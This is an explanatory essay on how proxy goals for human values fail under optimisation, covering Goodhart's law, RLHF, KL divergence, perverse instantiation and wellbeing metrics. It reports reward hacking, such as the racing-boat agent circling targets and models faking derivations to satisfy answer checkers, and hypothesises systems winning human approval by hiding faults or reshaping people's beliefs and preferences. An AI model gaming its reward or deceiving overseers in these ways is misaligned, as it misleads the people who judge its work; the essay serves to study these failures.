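# How Goals Meant to Capture Human Values Hold Up Under Strong Optimisation

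## Specified goals, proxies and optimisation pressure

School test scores are a reasonably good measure of what students have learned when little depends on them. In the United States, education policy came to rely on these scores as the main way to judge teachers. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) report in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that teachers and principals in Georgia, Texas, Nevada and several other states then altered their students' scores. The cheating also harmed honest teachers. A teacher who took over a class with inflated scores could appear to have made the students worse, and could lose their job as a result.

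People who build AI systems face the same difficulty. They cannot specify everything they care about, so they give the machine something they can write down or measure, and it works to increase that. *True value* is what the people concerned care about; formal models treat it as a function that scores every outcome. The *specified goal* is the objective that designers give a system or train it towards, whether they write it by hand or derive it from data. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity or learned score that stands in for true value. In the schools, education was the true value, the test score was the proxy, and the specified goal was to make the test score as high as possible.

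Treating true value as a single function is a convenient simplification, because people disagree about what is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that private preferences alone do not add up to a coherent measure of social welfare, so somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue. The simplification does give "wrong goal" an exact meaning. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which true value ranks the options. A proxy can double every score and still meet this standard, but it fails if it ranks a fluent falsehood above a clumsy truth.

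Usually nobody can tell how far a proxy has drifted from its goal, because people measure only the proxy. English emergency departments in the 2000s were an exception. The health service had set targets for waiting times, and official figures showed hospitals seeing 90% of patients within four hours. Thomas and Uminsky report that only 69% of surveyed patients said they were seen that quickly. Some hospitals had kept people waiting in ambulances. A survey is also a proxy, and patients misremember, but poor memory is unlikely to explain a 21-point gap.

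### How an AI system gets its goal

The oldest way to give a system a goal is to write the objective by hand. In reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what earns points, and a learning algorithm tries out behaviours and shifts towards those that earn more. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the system learned to score highly by circling around targets on the course, without ever finishing the race.

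For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic checker, a program that compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and gives a reward for a pass. Flattery has no effect on a checker, but the checker rewards only the final answer and does not assess the steps that led there, as Wang and colleagues note. A system that guesses correctly and then makes up a derivation therefore gets the same reward as one that worked the problem through.

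Neither method suits a request such as "explain this diagnosis kindly", for which nobody can write the test. Here developers use a *reward model*, which they train on human judgements so that it can score an AI system's outputs during training. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers start from a language model that can already produce fluent text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
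2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these comparisons.
3. They train the reward model to predict the choices. It gives each answer a number, r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is taken to be 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 means a preference about 88% of the time.
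4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People read few of these answers, if any.
5. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where KL is a statistical distance between the trained model and the reference model, and β sets the price of moving away.

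Step 4 is the weak point because training pushes the language model towards answers less and less like the ones people compared in step 2, which the reward model learned from. Some developers also replace the human judges with another AI model, which is cheaper and faster. The target is then one model's approximation of human values, and according to Wang and colleagues, it inherits that model's blind spots.

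Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on contract law to argue that even a more careful designer could not simply get the goal right. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Such gaps exist because the parties cannot foresee every event, drafting costs money, and a court could not verify some of the facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Courts and customs fill the gaps in a contract with what both sides must have meant, but nothing does this for a reward function unless somebody builds it.

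The analogy is good evidence that gaps will exist, but it gives little evidence of how much damage a gap does. Most people who buy peas under an imperfect contract still get edible peas. The damage depends on how hard the other party looks for the gap.

### Measuring how hard a system pushes

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system selects for outcomes that score high on its goal. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which means asking a model the same question n times, scoring the answers with the reward model and keeping only the top one. With n = 1, there is no pressure. With n = 10, the top answer is, on average, at about the 91st percentile of the model's ordinary answers, as ranked by the reward model. With n = 1,000, it is at about the 99.9th.

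The number n does not describe a model whose training has changed it, because training does not consist of drawing n answers and keeping one. For that case researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take an answer from the trained model, divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the original model, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the original would rarely have given. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. (Strictly it is not a distance, since swapping the two models changes the result.)

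Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of its own, which puts both kinds of pressure on one scale:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking every possible answer by its score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, so that the original model's answers spread evenly over that range. The highest-scoring of n draws has probability density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the highest-scoring answer, log u averages −1/n, and substituting this gives the formula, which is exact when no two answers tie.

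The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so sampling a hundred times as many answers adds only about 4.5 nats of optimisation pressure. Reaching 20 nats would take around 1.3 billion answers to each question. Training doesn't require this much sampling because each update shifts the model's probabilities directly, so it can apply much more pressure than selecting from a handful of samples.

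A large KL divergence does not show that optimisation improved the model. A model that switched to answering every question in Portuguese would diverge greatly from the original without becoming more helpful. Researchers learn more by comparing the proxy score with true value at the same KL divergence, in experiments where they can measure both.

### From monetary statistics to machine learning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win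 on points while the country is destroyed. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Readers often drop his condition that this applies to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before they finish.

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once people use it as a target, came from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation targeted monetary statistics that had moved reliably with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the remark.

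Goodhart describes his remark as a semi-jocular line based on limited observation, in an encyclopedia entry that a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have disturbed the statistics anyway, but he noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the statistics that the banks had chosen as targets. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

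In economics, Goodhart's law operates because people change their behaviour once something depends on a measure. Hennessy and Goodhart model this for machine learning. A statistician fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data, as a lender might for credit scores, and publishes it. Later applicants can alter their data at a cost, and they make the largest changes to the items with the most weight. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration and is the same for every item, the predictions are too high by the sum of the squared weights divided by the cost parameter. A statistician who knows the cost can subtract this error and predict as well as before, although applicants still bear the cost of manipulation that gains them nothing. Goodhart's law therefore does not always make predictions worse, but in this model avoiding the damage requires knowing in advance how the manipulation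 works.

In AI training, a proxy can fail even if nobody tries to cheat. The training algorithm searches through possible behaviours and reinforces whatever scores well, whether by exploiting a flaw in the score or by being actually good. Thomas and Uminsky observe that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition. AI researchers have split Goodhart's law into four variants, according to why the proxy and the goal diverge.

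Strathern's wording is too strong if taken literally. Wang and colleagues note that early in training, higher proxy scores do go with better answers, which is why the method is worth using. Much of the recent theory tries to find where this stops being true. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm.

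### A wrong goal, or the wrong lesson from a good one

A system can go wrong because its designers specified the wrong goal, or because it learned a different goal even though the specified one was fine. Suppose a designer rewards a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and every training maze has its exit in the top right corner. The system may learn to find exits or to head for the top right corner, and its training scores will be the same either way. If the exit is then moved, a system that learned to head for the corner will still go there instead of to the exit. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Evolution provides an example. Natural selection favoured whatever led to reproduction, but it produced humans, who want many other things and invented contraception.

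The score is usually enough to tell which fault a system has. The racing boat kept collecting points while failing to race, so the points were rewarding the wrong thing. The maze runner earns nothing in its empty corner, which means the fault is in what it learned. The two faults are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the near-synonyms of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designers intended. The distinction matters because the repairs differ. The boat needs a better goal, the maze runner needs more varied mazes, and a single system may need both.

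Most of the formal work on Goodhart's law concerns goals that designers specified wrongly. Researchers assume a system that pursues exactly the goal it has, and study what happens to true value as optimisation pressure rises. When does optimising a proxy further stop helping and start to do harm? Are human values so narrow a target that a small error in the goal ruins the outcome (the claim of value fragility)? If designers did get the goal right, would a system pursuing it respect people's bodies, property and choices, or use people as material?

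## Attempts to define human wellbeing as a goal, and how each fails

A designer who distrusts proxies such as test scores and game points might instead tell a system to make people's lives go well. The system then needs a definition of wellbeing that a machine can apply. Philosophers have argued over how to define wellbeing for more than two thousand years, and several of their answers have reappeared as proposals for AI.

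Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test such definitions by imagining a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories did exactly as it was told. Someone has fifty years to give the genie a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. The genie can use methods nobody expected and has no common sense to fill gaps in the wording. The likely result is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a system satisfies its goal in a way its designers never intended and would reject. The test deliberately assumes an extremely powerful system, so it identifies the outcome that scores highest under a goal, even though a weak system with the same goal might never come near it.

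### Visible signs of happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted future machines to love all humans. He proposed giving them emotions rather than laws, because he thought laws would always be ambiguous and worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes. Developers would first train a simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build its judgements permanently into a more powerful machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

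Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the machine could get the same reinforcement without any happy people. His examples included a euphoria drug and quintillions of tiny mannequins (quoted in an email by Hibbard, 2003). In a later draft chapter, he asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that is more accurate than any human and "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures.

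In a reply the next day, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that "fooled" was the wrong word. A machine is fooled only if it was trying to find out what the programmers meant, but this machine pursues whatever its recogniser classifies as a smile. While it is too weak to make molecular faces, the trainers have none to mark as mistakes. Once it can make them, the reinforcement from an enormous number of tiny faces outweighs any frowns from the programmers.

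In his essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky describes the learning problem behind this. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits all of these examples, and so does a rule that excludes them, so which one the machine learns depends on how its algorithm generalises. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of possible rules for sorting those forms into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number.

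This proves that the training examples alone do not guarantee the right rule. It doesn't show how likely the wrong one is, because every practical learning algorithm strongly favours some rules over others. Some researchers also think modern models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, have largely understood what people mean. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a well-known story about an army neural network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of spotting tanks, but he says he never found an original source for it.

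Yudkowsky's second argument assumes that Hibbard's recogniser works perfectly and counts only real, smiling human faces. Even then, he argues, a sufficiently powerful machine would score higher by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles than by pleasing them.

The two arguments describe different faults. In a *measurement failure*, the score fails to track the intended quantity, as when a picture counts as a smile. In a *definition failure*, the score tracks its quantity perfectly, but the quantity is the wrong one. Better sensors and more training examples help with measurement failures but not with definition failures. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an example of a pure definition failure. A man in a wheelchair has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. If he specifies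 only that she should be outside, an explosion that throws her body into the street would satisfy the goal.

Hibbard had seen part of the problem in 2001, when he warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because the machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children, and he suggested adding predictions of health and wealth to the machine's values. These additions rule out some bad outcomes, but the machine would still count an artificially induced smile as happiness. The more direct repair is to make the feeling itself the goal, instead of the facial expression.

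### Felt pleasure

Hedonistic utilitarians hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, so for them this goal needs no apology. It is also one that neuroscience might make precise. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, so that the sensation and the enjoyment of it involve separate neural activity. A machine told to maximise human pleasure could therefore use drugs or surgery to apply the strongest possible gloss to everything people sense. It could also alter their brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt as good as anything can. (If the goal covered any reward signal in any mind, the machine would not need to keep humans at all.)

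The people in this scenario really do feel bliss, so nothing has been mismeasured. But they have lost their friendships, their work, their curiosity and nearly everything else they once enjoyed.

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection in 1974 by describing an experience machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, and Nozick concluded that people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it. Hedonists can reply that the refusal is poor evidence, since people may simply distrust the device or dislike giving up the life they know. Muehlhauser and Helm claim only that such cases are "intuition pumps", thought experiments that prompt a judgement without proving it.

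The hedonist's reply is less convincing when the question is what goal to give a powerful machine. If hedonism is false and the machine acts on it, people would lose everything else they valued, and those who might have objected would be too content to do so. Minimising suffering is no safer as a goal because, as Muehlhauser and Helm point out, a machine could best achieve it by painlessly killing everyone.

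A designer could count only the pleasure people take in things that are really happening to them, such as a friendship or a discovery, which would exclude pleasure produced by electrodes. But the designer would then have to define friendship and discovery for the machine, and pleasure was an attractive goal because it seemed to make such definitions unnecessary.

### Reported life satisfaction

Designers could ask each person how satisfied they are with their life, instead of deciding what makes a life good. Survey respondents usually give a number from 0 to 10. Economists have turned these answers into a unit called the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The British government uses it to compare policies.

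A machine that maximised these numbers would have several easy ways to raise them. It could pressure respondents or survey them only on sunny weekends, either of which would distort the measurement. It could also persuade people to expect less of life. They would then honestly report being satisfied, although their health, income and friendships were no better than before.

A single score can hide problems even when no one manipulates it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) objects that a life satisfaction score gives little warning when one part of a person's life is getting worse. More specific survey scores can also miss such changes. Someone's loneliness score may stay level while they spend fewer hours with the people they love and have fewer people to call when they are ill. Surveys are also expensive and slow. Ruan and colleagues would therefore combine them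 with records of what people do and what happens to them, such as sickness absence or use of health services.

Records are also ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that when more people use support services, either more people are in trouble or help has become easier to get. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of medical records in which accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors of a future stroke. The records showed only who had gone to a doctor and been diagnosed with a stroke, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. A system trained to reduce the number of recorded strokes could succeed by keeping people away from doctors.

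### Satisfaction of present preferences

Preferences have an advantage over pleasure as a goal, because most people's preferences are about the world. Someone who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by falsely believing they have written one, so Nozick's machine would not satisfy that preference. A system that satisfied preferences would have to bring about what people actually want.

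The machine could also change what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why this might be easier than satisfying the preferences people already have. Each person's preferences are partly inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies all of them, and different people's preferences conflict, as when two candidates want the same job. Both problems disappear if the machine rewires everyone to want only to lie on the ground. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against fulfilling human values in this way.

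Philosophers already knew of a slower version, which they call *adaptive preferences*. People who have few options often come to want little. A girl whose family has never let her go to school may sincerely say that she doesn't want to go, and a system that relied on her answer would count her preference as satisfied. Hardship produces such preferences without anyone intending it, but a machine built to satisfy preferences would have an incentive to produce them deliberately, because modest wishes are easier to satisfy.

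One possible repair is to score the world by the preferences people had on the day the machine was switched on. This removes the incentive to change people's preferences, but it holds people to wishes they may outgrow and gives no weight to anyone not yet born. Muehlhauser and Helm prefer to use what people *would* want if they knew more, had more of the desires they wish they had, and had made their desires consistent. Their example is Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition.

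Wellbeing defined as what people would want after ideal reflection is probably the hardest goal here to attack with a counterexample, because the definition excludes any outcome that people would reject on reflection. But nobody can observe these ideal preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm list the open questions, including which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include, whether the results would agree, and how much error the method can tolerate. They hope that neuroscience can help. The brain seems to have a habitual system for valuing things and a more deliberate one, and they speculated in 2012 that the deliberate system might contain a more consistent set of preferences for researchers to extract. A developer who adopted this better definition would have a much harder measurement problem, because they would still have to train the system on some proxy for ideal preferences.

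### Stated approval

Hibbard revised his design in 2004 to use two sets of learning processes. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced when the humans it currently recognised agreed with its judgement. The other would learn how to act, reinforced by human happiness. He wanted the definition of happiness to keep up with a changing world, which a recogniser trained once and then fixed could not do.

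Yudkowsky replied that the machine would mass-produce objects that it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. His example shows that the design is circular. Only those whom the system currently recognises as human can correct its concept of happiness, and they also correct its concept of who is human. If it starts to recognise the wrong things as human, their agreement can confirm the error.

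Suppose instead that the system always knows who is human and asks real people whether they approve. The easiest way to win their approval is often to change what they see or believe, since people judge a result by what they know of it. For example, a builder who plasters over damp can win the same approval from a customer as one who fixes it. Developers of commercial AI products already train on user approval, so this failure can happen before superintelligence exists.

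People are also worse judges of their own choices than they suppose. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. The choice was minor, so the result may not carry over to large decisions, but it suggests that people's sincere reports of having got what they wanted are weaker evidence than they seem.

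Designers can give people more information before they judge, or ask them to judge again a year later. Both methods help against simple concealment, but they are not much use if people depend on the system for their information, which becomes more likely as the system becomes more capable.

### Composite indices of flourishing

If no single quantity captures a good life, a designer can instead use a list of things that make life good. Philosophers have drawn up long lists of this kind, and Arbital's *Complexity of value* uses William Frankena's as its example. The article notes that many items on it seem to have no simple definition that would separate the valuable cases from the worthless ones. The designer would therefore still have to work out what counts as valuable for each of those items.

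The proposal by Ruan and colleagues is a recent and detailed attempt. They define flourishing by six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing) and combine them into one score:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

The letters stand for the six dimensions in that order, and the weights ω add up to 1. The paper then suggests that an AI system could maximise αΠ + βF, where Π is an ordinary target such as profit or engagement and α and β set the balance. As material abundance grows, β would rise towards 1.

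A weighted sum lets a gain in one dimension offset a loss in another. Suppose six equally weighted dimensions each score 6 out of 10. If two of them rise to 9 and the score for relationships falls to 1, the average rises from 6 to about 6.2. One remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root. In this example, the geometric mean falls from 6 to about 5.1. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues cite as a related effort, uses a geometric mean to score language models' answers across seven dimensions.

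Ruan and colleagues also add floors. Under their rules, an AI project should normally go ahead only if it raises total flourishing compared with what would have happened otherwise, no dimension falls below an agreed level and no group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights and measures, and the project must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs and gets 15% more output with 12% fewer errors, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The project would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under these rules the company would have to redesign it.

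Setting a floor for each dimension of wellbeing protects only the dimensions on the list. Ruan and colleagues discuss an influential psychological scale that has autonomy as one of its six components. Their own six dimensions don't include autonomy, although they suggest it as a measure for workers. A system could keep all six scores high while making most of people's decisions for them, unless the people who chose the indicators had thought to prevent this. Indicators can also stop tracking wellbeing when a system optimises for them. Ruan and colleagues suggest divorce rates as one sign of how relationships are faring, but a system could lower the divorce rate most easily by making divorce difficult.

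### Using a metric to check a system or to steer it

Companies that reject a wellbeing metric still use some other metric in its place. According to Thomas and Uminsky, Google once said in a blog post that people watching more YouTube was a sign that they were happier with what they found there. Asking people whether they were glad they had watched would also have been an imperfect measure of wellbeing, but a closer one.

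Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, make the broader case for wellbeing as an objective, because psychologists have spent decades learning to measure it and it covers many of the harms that worry people about AI. They cite Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see online), as arguing in 2020 that wellbeing is broad enough to cover concerns such as misinformation and inequality and measurable enough for engineers to use. They also cite a review that recommends broad wellbeing frameworks such as IEEE 7010, an engineering standard for assessing how AI systems affect human wellbeing. They say neither source settles whether the existing metrics are good enough or what would happen if systems optimised them.

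Thomas and Uminsky think that several metrics are safer than one, because it is harder to game several at once. For example, the law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. Padding a timesheet raises a lawyer's billable hours but doesn't improve their mentoring or the quality of their work. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining the metrics into a single score.

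That advice matters even more for an AI system, because a training algorithm usually needs one number. Suppose the score is a weighted sum in which indicator *i* has weight wᵢ and raising it by one point takes effort cᵢ. The system gains the most per unit of effort by raising the indicator with the largest wᵢ/cᵢ, which will often be the one that is easiest to fake. Setting a minimum for each indicator makes the system raise the others too, but only until they reach their minimums. Extra indicators also add little protection if they share a weakness, such as six survey questions that the same tired employee rushes through in two minutes.

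A metric faces much less optimisation pressure when people use it to audit a system than when the system maximises it. Suppose a company trains a recommender on one objective and an outside body surveys its users every six months. Training does not reward the recommender for altering the survey answers, so they remain fairly good evidence about the users. The company may still put some pressure on the metric by building several versions and releasing whichever does best in the survey, but this is much weaker selection than a training run can apply.

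Another reason to use wellbeing for audits rather than as a training target is that it changes slowly, while AI systems adjust quickly, as Van der Maden and colleagues observe. A developer cannot wait a year for each training result, so training optimises a faster substitute instead, such as clicks or the tone of a message. A yearly audit can measure wellbeing directly, but this works only if people can still reverse the harm when the results arrive.

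Ruan and colleagues propose to put flourishing into the objective function, but they also describe their framework as a decision aid and "not a ready-made universal reward function". These two uses are hard to reconcile. The decision aid is easier to defend, because the framework's floors and rules about affected groups rely on people who can look at the separate results and refuse a project. If a system maximises F alone, those people have no part in the decision. Ruan and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in a field trial.

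An audit can still miss a definition failure, since it may use the same incomplete list as the designers. Thomas and Uminsky therefore want companies to combine metrics with first-hand accounts from the people affected. They quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who points out that nobody can know in advance which metrics would capture users' experiences, because nobody can foresee all of those experiences. An employee describing in her own words how the new software has affected her job may report a harm that no indicator covers.

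## How selecting on a proxy turns from helpful to harmful

A life satisfaction survey is an imperfect measure of wellbeing, but a city that funds the programmes with the best survey results will probably do more good than one that picks programmes at random. Selecting on a proxy usually helps at first. Whether it later stops helping or starts to do harm depends on how the proxy diverges from true value.

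### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can fail. In the first, *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error. Suppose a city pilots 200 counselling programmes and keeps the one whose clients report the highest satisfaction. That programme is probably good, but its clients were probably also unusually cheerful, so its results will drop when the city expands it. The city has still done better than if it had chosen at random. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest of the four to beat, since someone who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for the noise with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on evidence.

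In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches options unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Adults who sleep seven hours usually feel better than adults who sleep five, but a system that maximised hours of sleep would keep people sedated. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. Someone may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of data, such as a straight line where the true relationship curves. Or a different process may take over beyond some point, as when wind is too fast for an instrument to measure and its readings come out too low. Sedation is an example of the second, because it produces sleep in a way that played no part in the original observations.

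*Causal* Goodhart arises when an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. People who often eat with friends tend to report more satisfying lives, partly because good health makes both easier. Counting shared dinners is therefore a fair way to find satisfied people. But a system that booked dinners for people too ill to enjoy them would raise the count without making anyone healthier. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the original relationship perfectly. A planner may have an accurate model of wind speeds, but building enough windmills in one place changes the wind.

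*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. If the city pays care homes according to their residents' reported satisfaction, a home can coach residents before the survey or turn away applicants who seem unhappy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The other party can also exploit a selection it knows is coming. A company could run small trials of many wellbeing apps and submit only the expensive ones that happened to score well. The city would then select on those scores and pay high prices for apps that scored well by luck.

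### One bad option in a thousand

A small example of extremal failure shows how selection can go from helping to harming. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 options have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and proxy scores equal to those values. The remaining option scores 2 but is worth −1. It might be a treatment that makes people report perfect contentment by dulling their judgement.

A system samples n options and keeps the one with the highest score. With probability 0.999^n the sample contains no bad option, and the best of n evenly spread values averages n/(n + 1). Otherwise the bad option outscores everything else and the system gets −1. The expected true value is therefore

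0.999^n · n/(n + 1) − (1 − 0.999^n)

| n | Average proxy score | Average true value | Chance of choosing a bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | −0.26 | 63% |

The proxy score keeps rising as n grows, but true value peaks at n = 22. Beyond about n = 290, the system does worse than if it had picked at random, and true value approaches −1 as n grows further.

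Tests under weak selection give little sign that stronger selection will do harm. Across all the options, the correlation between proxy and true value is about 0.95. A tester who checks 100 random options has a 90% chance of finding no bad ones, and the proxy then looks perfect. Testing the selection process itself is not much better. If the tester runs best-of-10 fifty times and measures the true value of every winner, there is a 61% chance that all fifty are fine. The results also seem to justify more selection, since best-of-10 clearly beats random choice. Even a tester who knew the exact average true value for every n up to 20 would see it improve at each step.

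Making the bad option rarer only postpones the peak. If it becomes a thousand times rarer, going from one in a thousand options to one in a million, the peak moves from n = 22 to about n = 706, which allows only about 32 times as much sampling. *Embedded Agency* relates extremal failure to the difference between interpolating between known points and extrapolating beyond them. Behaviour can change sharply as a system applies more optimisation pressure, which makes this failure harder to anticipate than ordinary regression.

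The bad option in this example is easier to find than it would be in reality. Its score of 2 stands out because everything else scores below 1, so a tester who looked only at the highest-scoring options would soon find it. The example is also harsher than some real cases, because it assumes that the bad option outscores every good one. If the bad option scored 0.8, strong selection would favour good options with higher scores.

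### When the proxy is true value plus error

A more general approach is to treat the proxy as true value plus error and work out how much each contributes to a very high score. If the two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance, they are statistically interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of any gain in the proxy. A score 10 points above average then reflects an expected 5 points of true value and 5 of error. With unequal variances, true value's share is its variance divided by the total variance. Selecting for higher scores still increases true value, but by less than it increases the proxy.

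The result changes if extreme errors are more common. Under a normal distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of more than three. Under a power law whose tail falls as 1/x³, errors above any given size are only eight times more common than errors above twice that size. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

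Suppose an option's score is its true value, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an error, and a system keeps only options that score above 10. An option worth 1 then needs an error above 9, and an option worth 0 needs an error above 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly everything that passes is worth close to 1. If the probability of an error above x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, an error above 9 is only 1.4 times as likely as one above 10. If the threshold then rises to 100, an option worth 1 is only 3% more likely to pass than an option worth 0, so the selected options are worth about as much on average as options picked at random.

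The result depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail. If both follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, half of the gain in the proxy is still a gain in true value on average, for the same reason as before. But any single winner's score probably comes almost entirely from one or the other.

### Regimes of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind by tracking the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and *strong* when it turns negative, making further selection harmful.

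When true value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and true value approaches zero extremely slowly as selection strengthens, and true value keeps rising. If true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and small errors follow an exponential distribution, true value rises and levels off a little below its maximum. If the errors follow a power law instead, true value rises and then falls back to the average of the unselected options. When both true value and error follow power laws, the proxy remains an excellent guide if the error has the thinner tail, but the correlation turns negative if the error has the thicker tail. In one plotted example of this last case, the harm begins only among roughly the top one in four million options, far beyond what most tests would sample.

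El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on selection. If the proxy has correlation ρ with true value, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may do harm. Under this rule, a system could keep as few as the top 14% with a correlation of 0.99, but would need a correlation of 0.99995 to keep only the top 1%. The rule can be much too strict. In the one-in-a-thousand example, where the errors are neither independent nor power-law, it would stop selection at about the top third, although selecting more strongly keeps helping until the system is picking the best of 22 options.

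If the error is independent of true value, selecting for high scores never does worse on average than choosing at random, because an option with higher true value needs a smaller error to pass any threshold and so is at least as likely to pass. Selection does worse than random only if bad options tend to get the large positive errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. This happens because worse options have heavier-tailed errors, and strong selection favours the options with the heaviest tails.

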